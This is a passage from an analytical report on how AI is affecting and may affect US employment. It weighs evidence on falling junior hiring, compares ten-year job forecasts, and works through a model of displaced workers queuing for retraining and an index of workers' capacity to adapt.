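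Excess hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30, ending about 17 points below its starting level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result, so the tax change is also an unlikely cause.

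Studies disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and the loss of junior jobs. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it explained much of the link in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI exposure in the ADP data. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

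Education matters most and is the hardest factor to interpret. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. The larger gap is closer to the truth if AI mainly replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, because the comparison then removes part of AI's own effect. The smaller gap is closer if something else has hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.

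A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because many of them don't yet have a job. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) examines why the unemployment rate of people aged 18 to 24 rose by 3.5 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. It attributes the largest share of the rise to falling job openings and about a third to rising demand for AI skills. This split is hard to trust. If firms stop advertising junior jobs because of AI, the method counts that as part of the general fall in openings. The method also implies, implausibly, that shrinking factory employment lowered recent graduates' unemployment by 1.6 points.

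*Class of 2026*, from EPI, a Washington think tank that focuses on workers' interests, argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who hold fewer exposed jobs. That is good evidence of a general slowdown. But in the ADP data, among occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, so the slowdown didn't affect all of them equally.

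Timing is the biggest problem with attributing the decline in hiring to AI. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when very few American firms used AI. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other causes, the decline became notable only in 2024, when the models were better and more firms had them.

Two other results in the payroll study are hard to explain without AI. Young people's employment fell about 10 percent more for each standard deviation increase in how far an occupation's Claude use leaned toward handing over whole tasks, but it had no such link to use that assisted a person. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states may also have more remote work and technology jobs. Most plausibly, other causes started the slowdown and AI has deepened it since about 2024, though nobody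 has measured well by how much.

### Programmers, call centers and freelancers

The number of computer programmers in the US fell 27.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of software developers fell 0.3 percent, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor that cites the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Programmers mostly write code to someone else's specification, while developers also decide what to build. Some programmers may simply have changed job titles, and their numbers had been shrinking since about 2000. SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly, and that job advertisements for developers had grown faster than those for other jobs over the past year. Young developers did much worse, with employment among those aged 22 to 25 nearly 20 percent below its late 2022 peak, according to the first version of the ADP study,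 published in August 2025.

SIEPR describes a large call center where an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent, and by 30 percent for the least skilled agents. To solve the same number of problems, a center with that assistant needs 13 percent fewer hours of work (1/1.15 = 0.87). Software that answers calls without an agent would save far more labor.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that, within months of ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in kinds of work it could do, such as writing and proofreading, were getting about 2 percent fewer contracts a month and earning about 5 percent less, relative to freelancers in other kinds of work. These losses are small, but they come from the weakest version of the software. For translators, the best available figure is the 9 percent fall in American employment mentioned earlier, part of which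 may predate language models.

Writing, translation and small programming jobs share three features that let software take them over early. A client can hand over each piece separately, without rearranging anyone else's work, as AT&T had to when it replaced its operators. The work also starts and ends as a computer file, so using the software requires no new equipment. And the buyer can check the result fairly easily by running the code or reading the draft, except in translation, where a client who can't read the language may not notice mistakes. Clients who use freelancers can also cut back without laying anyone off, for example by ordering 12 articles this month after buying 20 last month.

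Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes a similar argument from the Banque de France figures, which show a 28 percent fall in junior hires in office jobs. It attributes the fall to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. But junior hires would also fall if firms had stopped hiring beginners because they couldn't train them remotely. Freelance work is a better test, because clients don't train freelancers.

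Some firms have also laid off staff and cited AI as the reason. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, reports that the first such cases were mainly in finance and information technology, and suspects that some of these firms had other motives.

### What missing hires cost

An employer that reduces its workforce by not hiring avoids severance pay, and the harm falls on people who would otherwise have been hired. Unemployment figures by occupation miss much of this harm, because the Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, and someone looking for a first job has none. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is counted as employed.

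*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rates each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to take, then compares graduates' employment and earnings before and after late 2022 using Census Bureau data. It reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed graduates and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

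How long such a loss lasts will matter more than its size in the first year. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and the gap took ten years to close. They caught up partly by moving to better employers once firms were hiring again, but moving won't help if firms no longer need beginners in that occupation.

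Young people may avoid some of the loss by choosing other careers, as they did after towns automated their telephone exchanges. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis quoted in Fortune (2026), students have usually taken a few years to respond to graduates' job prospects, because they have to see the results first and can't easily change majors late, but they may be responding faster this time. EIG, a Washington think tank, found no sign that students were avoiding exposed degrees or that graduates were entering different occupations. This could be consistent with the lower earnings if graduates are doing the same kind of work for employers who pay less.

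If employers hire a fifth fewer beginners for the next ten years, there will then be about a fifth fewer people with ten years' experience, unless people switch in from other occupations. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because hiring fewer beginners saves it salaries now, while the shortage will affect every firm that wants experienced staff, and a beginner it trains may leave for a competitor.

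*On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses résumé data to model how people move from jobs such as financial analyst into management. In the model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the jobs further up that career path, presumably because fewer people have learned to do them. When young people can learn similar skills by starting in another occupation, pay is less affected and the gains from automation are more evenly shared.

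Firms might need fewer experienced workers in ten years, or beginners might learn faster with AI, as the least skilled call center agents seem to have done. If neither happens, increasing the number of workers with ten years of experience will take a decade.

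## Forecasts of the next ten years set against what workers can absorb

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that the United States will have 3.5 percent more jobs in 2035 than in 2025. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, where anyone can enter a prediction, is 4 percent fewer. Economists at Goldman Sachs think AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers. The first two figures are changes in the total number of jobs, while the third counts displaced workers, and all three rest on different assumptions, so the forecasters disagree less than it seems.

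### What each forecast assumes

The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so its job total depends mainly on the size of the labor force. This method could not project mass unemployment even if AI were about to cause it. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would project more output and the same number of jobs. The Bureau also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

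AI does affect the Bureau's figures for individual occupations. The Bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4 percent, or 752,100 jobs, and TechInformed reports projected declines of 34 percent for typists and 26 percent for data entry keyers. But office work's share of all jobs would fall only from about 11.0 to 10.2 percent over ten years, a drop of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.07 points between 2014 and 2024. It would be odd for the decline to slow by more than half just as software became able to draft letters and process forms, though the remaining office jobs may be harder to automate than the ones already gone.

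Metaculus forecasters expect employment to be 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. Metaculus uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected growth of about 3 percent as a rough picture of an economy with little AI. That is reasonable for total employment, because the Bureau assumes full employment, which keeps any AI unemployment out of the total. Metaculus has a good record overall, but these questions look further ahead than most of those it has scored. The published medians also don't show how much individual forecasters disagree.

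Goldman economist Joseph Briggs bases his estimate of job displacement on a forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent in rich countries, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg 2026). In August 2025 he and a colleague estimated that this would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. By June 2026 the estimate was about 9 percent, or 15 million people over a decade, and in October Briggs added that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3 percent. The 15 percent assumption had not changed, so the increase must have come from another part of the calculation. Displaced workers can find other jobs, so displacing 9 percent of workers would not necessarily reduce employment by 9 percent.

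In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. Firms could displace a great many office workers years before AI meets such a demanding standard.

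| Forecaster | Method | What it forecasts | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Past trends with cautious adjustments | 3.5% more jobs than in 2025 | 2035 | Full employment, and technology advancing at its past pace |
| Metaculus | Median of many individual forecasts | 4% fewer jobs than in 2025 | 2035 | Left to each forecaster |
| Goldman Sachs | Estimate of displacement from a productivity gain | Up to 9% of workers displaced | Over about a decade | AI raises productivity by 15% |
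| Forecasting Research Institute | Survey of experts and superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047–2050 | It happens this century |

### A fast break or slow diffusion

The case for a fast break rests on how quickly AI is improving. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, it would pass a working month in the autumn of 2027 and a working year about twelve months later.

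Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research behind new models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share may be inaccurate. If progress does speed up, AI could replace jobs soon after, because a model that can handle a month-long project could also do much of the work of fitting AI into a firm, such as connecting it to old databases.

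Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI will diffuse slowly, with its effects arriving only as fast as people and organizations change. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

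METR's 27-hour estimate is for software tasks with checkable answers, where Kapoor and colleagues would also expect AI to do best. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much paid work resembles those tasks and whether AI can remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. AI could do a lot of the rewiring that AT&T needed for dial telephones, but it can't change who is liable for a missed tumor. Software and routine writing could plausibly change within a few years while medicine takes decades, in which case a single national adoption rate would describe neither.

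Even without such obstacles, displacement takes time. One Metaculus forecaster expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace established ones, and gives the example of workers who developed photographs. Their technology was nearly obsolete by 2010, but their numbers took another five years to halve.

### A model of the queue for new work

Levy Yeyati turns the dispute over speed into a calculation. Let i be the share of work that firms will finally automate, with one worker for each unit of work. If adoption follows the logistic curve, with a the share of the ceiling reached and k the rate, the number of workers newly displaced each year, as a share of the workforce, is

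i · k · a(1 − a).

This peaks at i·k/4, when adoption is halfway to its ceiling. Displaced workers join a queue, U, for retraining and new work. Each year a fraction r of the queue moves into new work and a fraction m leaves the labor force for good, so

dU/dt = i·k·a(1 − a) − (r + m)U.

Goldman's upper figure gives an i of 9 percent, far below the 30 to 45 percent that Levy Yeyati takes from estimates of routine work. At k = 0.3, the peak flow is about 0.7 percent of the workforce a year, or 1.15 million of today's 170 million jobs. At k = 1, it is 2.25 percent a year, or 3.8 million jobs.

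The length of the queue depends on r. Levy Yeyati puts r between 0.2 and 0.5 a year, which means an average wait of two to five years. Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics suggest that displaced Americans currently find work faster than that. Its report *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it because of a closure, too little work or an abolished position. Of those displaced between 2023 and 2025, 66.1 percent were working in January 2026. If the job losses were spread evenly over the three years and everyone found work at the same constant rate, r would be about 0.9. But many of those people could take a similar job elsewhere, so Levy Yeyati's range may be more accurate for people whose whole occupation is shrinking.

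If nobody gives up, the queue cannot exceed the peak flow divided by r, because a queue that long would lose people at least as fast as new ones arrived. The queue stays below this bound because the flow is at its peak only briefly. The table shows the bound and the queue's maximum length as shares of the workforce. We found the maximum length by solving the equation numerically.

| r, per year | k = 0.3: upper bound | k = 0.3: longest queue | k = 1: upper bound | k = 1: longest queue |
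|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

At k = 1 and r = 0.2 the bound is useless, because it exceeds the 9 percent of workers who are ever displaced. The longest queue in that case is about 5 percent of the workforce, on top of ordinary unemployment. In the most favorable case the longest queue is 0.7 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

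### Compared with normal turnover

American employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025 and hired 63.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). A peak of 1.15 million AI displacements a year would add about 5 percent to those layoffs and discharges, and even 3.8 million would add only 18 percent. But the 21.2 million includes people fired for poor work and people whose seasonal jobs ended, so almost any shock looks small next to it.

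The displaced worker survey is a better comparison because it counts only people who lost jobs for business reasons. It found 7.4 million of them between 2023 and 2025, including those who had held their jobs only briefly, or about 2.5 million a year (1.5 percent of the workforce). In the peak year, AI would increase that annual total by nearly half at k = 0.3 and raise it to two and a half times its current level at k = 1.

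Employers could absorb some of these losses through ordinary departures. The Bureau's estimates of departures from an occupation count both people who leave the labor force and people who move to another occupation (*Occupational separations*, 2018). In customer service, these departures come to roughly one worker in eight each year, judging by the projected openings and the size of the occupation.

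If AI eliminates certain jobs entirely and adoption follows a logistic curve, the share of the remaining jobs lost each year is k·a, where k is the curve's growth rate and a is the fraction of adoption completed. That share rises as adoption proceeds. If one worker in eight leaves each year, an employer who stopped hiring could avoid layoffs until adoption was about 40 percent complete at k = 0.3, but only until it was 12.5 percent complete at k = 1.

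Job losses are much easier to absorb when they are spread across more workers. Suppose the 9 percent comes from occupations that employ 30 percent of the workforce. At the peak, even k = 1 would then remove about 9 percent of their remaining jobs a year, less than the one in eight who leave. In principle, employers could cut all of those jobs without layoffs by hiring fewer new workers. But most office jobs probably have lower turnover than customer service, and people quit less when there are fewer jobs to go to. Quits had already fallen by 1.3 million in 2025.

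A recession would bring more displacement and fewer quits. Briggs, like the economists who studied routine jobs, found that firms automate mostly in downturns. Across 25 occupations disrupted by past technologies, employment fell an extra 4 percent over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. In an occupation of a million people, a three-point rise would mean about 120,000 more lost jobs. Some of these occupations may have been sensitive to recessions anyway, so technology may not account for the whole effect. Still, displacement in the worst year of a real transition could be well above i·k/4, which is the peak of a smooth curve.

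No such surge has appeared in the totals yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026, the same as in January.

### What the model leaves out

The ceiling i is fixed, but AI that keeps improving would raise it. A second wave of displacement could then begin before the queue from the first had cleared. Levy Yeyati acknowledges this and says that the ceiling really depends on AI's capabilities, prices and regulation.

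The basic model also contains no new kinds of work, so displaced workers can find jobs only by pushing down wages in the work that remains. In an extension, new tasks appear along their own logistic curve. The faster they appear, the fewer people give up and the faster firms can safely adopt AI, but wages recover fully only if there are also enough new tasks. Levy Yeyati gives no numbers for this version, and nobody has a good way to forecast how many new tasks there will be.

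The weakest part is the rule for when people give up. With q as the number of new arrivals in the queue divided by the number moving into new work, and w as the wage in the remaining work relative to its starting level, Levy Yeyati sets

m = 0.02 + 0.12q − 0.15w,

and never lets m fall below zero. The 0.12 and the 0.15 are illustrative values, which the paper proposes to estimate later from differences between countries. The rule is meant to represent people losing hope as the queue gets longer, but q is highest at the very start, when the queue is almost empty and the first displaced workers are arriving. By the time the queue is longest, q is close to one. The model therefore makes people most likely to give up when the wait should be shortest.

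Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as limited, but in the equations, doubling the queue doubles the number of people who move into new work. A fixed number of places would make the argument about speed much stronger. Suppose the country could move at most 0.75 percent of its workforce into new work each year. With i at 9 percent and k at 0.3, the flow of displaced workers never exceeds that limit, so no queue forms. At k = 1, the flow exceeds the limit for about four and a half years, the queue reaches 3.9 percent of the workforce, and the last person to join waits more than five years. Real retraining capacity is probably somewhere between fixed and growing in proportion to the queue, since colleges can add courses but need time to do so.

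### Whether to slow adoption

Levy Yeyati's economic case for slowing AI is that a firm deciding when to automate counts its own savings but ignores the harm to others. Each layoff lengthens other unemployed workers' wait for a new job, and some people never work again. In the paper's main example, with i at 35 percent and r at 0.2, participation falls from 100 percent of the working-age population to 93.2 percent at k = 0.15 and to 85.3 percent at k = 1. The best speed for society is 0.36, compared with an "illustrative" market speed of 0.90.

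These numbers support only a modest slowdown. The paper's fits to surveys of AI adoption put k between 0.3 and 0.6, so the best speed is already within the range of current estimates. Workers' total earnings are also almost the same at either speed, differing by 0.7 percent after a century, because fewer people remain in work but at higher wages. The case for slowing therefore depends on how heavily society weighs people leaving work permanently. Levy Yeyati counts this as five times as bad as unemployment for the same length of time, which is a value judgment.

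The main argument against slowing adoption is that it delays the gains, including cheaper services for people who have not lost their jobs. Levy Yeyati prefers to expand retraining before displacement peaks and then let adoption speed up. He also suggests subsidizing firms to retrain their own staff, who would then never join the queue for retraining. Governments could still influence the speed of adoption through liability rules, industry standards and the timing of their own purchases.

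That plan needs retraining to work when many people need it at once. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes a working paper that found good returns to retraining for AI-exposed workers, only 25 percent lower than for other trainees. But the paper found them mostly in years when employers were short of workers. A wave of displacement would produce the opposite conditions, so r would probably fall as the queue grew.

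### Which exposed workers could cope

The model gives every displaced worker the same chance of finding new work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure how those chances differ. Their index covers 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of American workers and combines four things:

- Savings, measured as the typical worker's wealth excluding homes, vehicles and businesses, minus unsecured debts.
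- Transferable skills, measured as how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- Local density, meaning how many jobs there are per square mile where people in the occupation live.
- Age, measured as the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights and convert the result to a percentile. An occupation that scores 75 has more capacity to adapt than the occupations of 75 percent of American workers. Manning and Aguirre then compare these scores with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to language models, counting tasks that need added software at half weight.

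Most workers who are highly exposed to AI are relatively well placed to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
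| Office clerks, general | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, general | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 64% | 97 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 50% | 99 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 |

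The 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations, and the three largest account for about five million of them. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Customer service representatives are not among the ten occupations.

These workers are more evenly spread across the country than the factory workers who competed with Chinese imports. In 90 percent of metropolitan and smaller urban areas, they make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers. Their share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Stillwater, Oklahoma, and Carson City, Nevada, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

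Workers exposed to AI owe much of their advantage to savings. Across occupations, exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people search longer without hardship, but Manning and Aguirre found limited evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. Exposed workers such as marketing managers may therefore be better able to cope with a long spell of unemployment than to avoid one.

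Nobody has yet tested the index against what happens to displaced workers, and results from the official survey are mixed. In January 2026, 72.9 percent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had new jobs, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64, which supports including age in the index. But 69.2 percent of those from sales and office jobs were working again, compared with 65.3 percent of those from management and professional jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers that difference too small to be meaningful, but a clear disadvantage for office workers should have shown up. The index may better predict who suffers while out of work or who takes a pay cut. Only about 49 percent of displaced workers who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

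Manning and colleagues caution that the index is most useful when displacement is isolated, because it draws on studies of people who lost their jobs while related occupations stayed healthy. The skills measure is a weighted average of how similar other occupations are to a worker's own, so it would not reflect a general shortage of jobs. If all those occupations lost half their jobs, an office clerk's score would stay the same.
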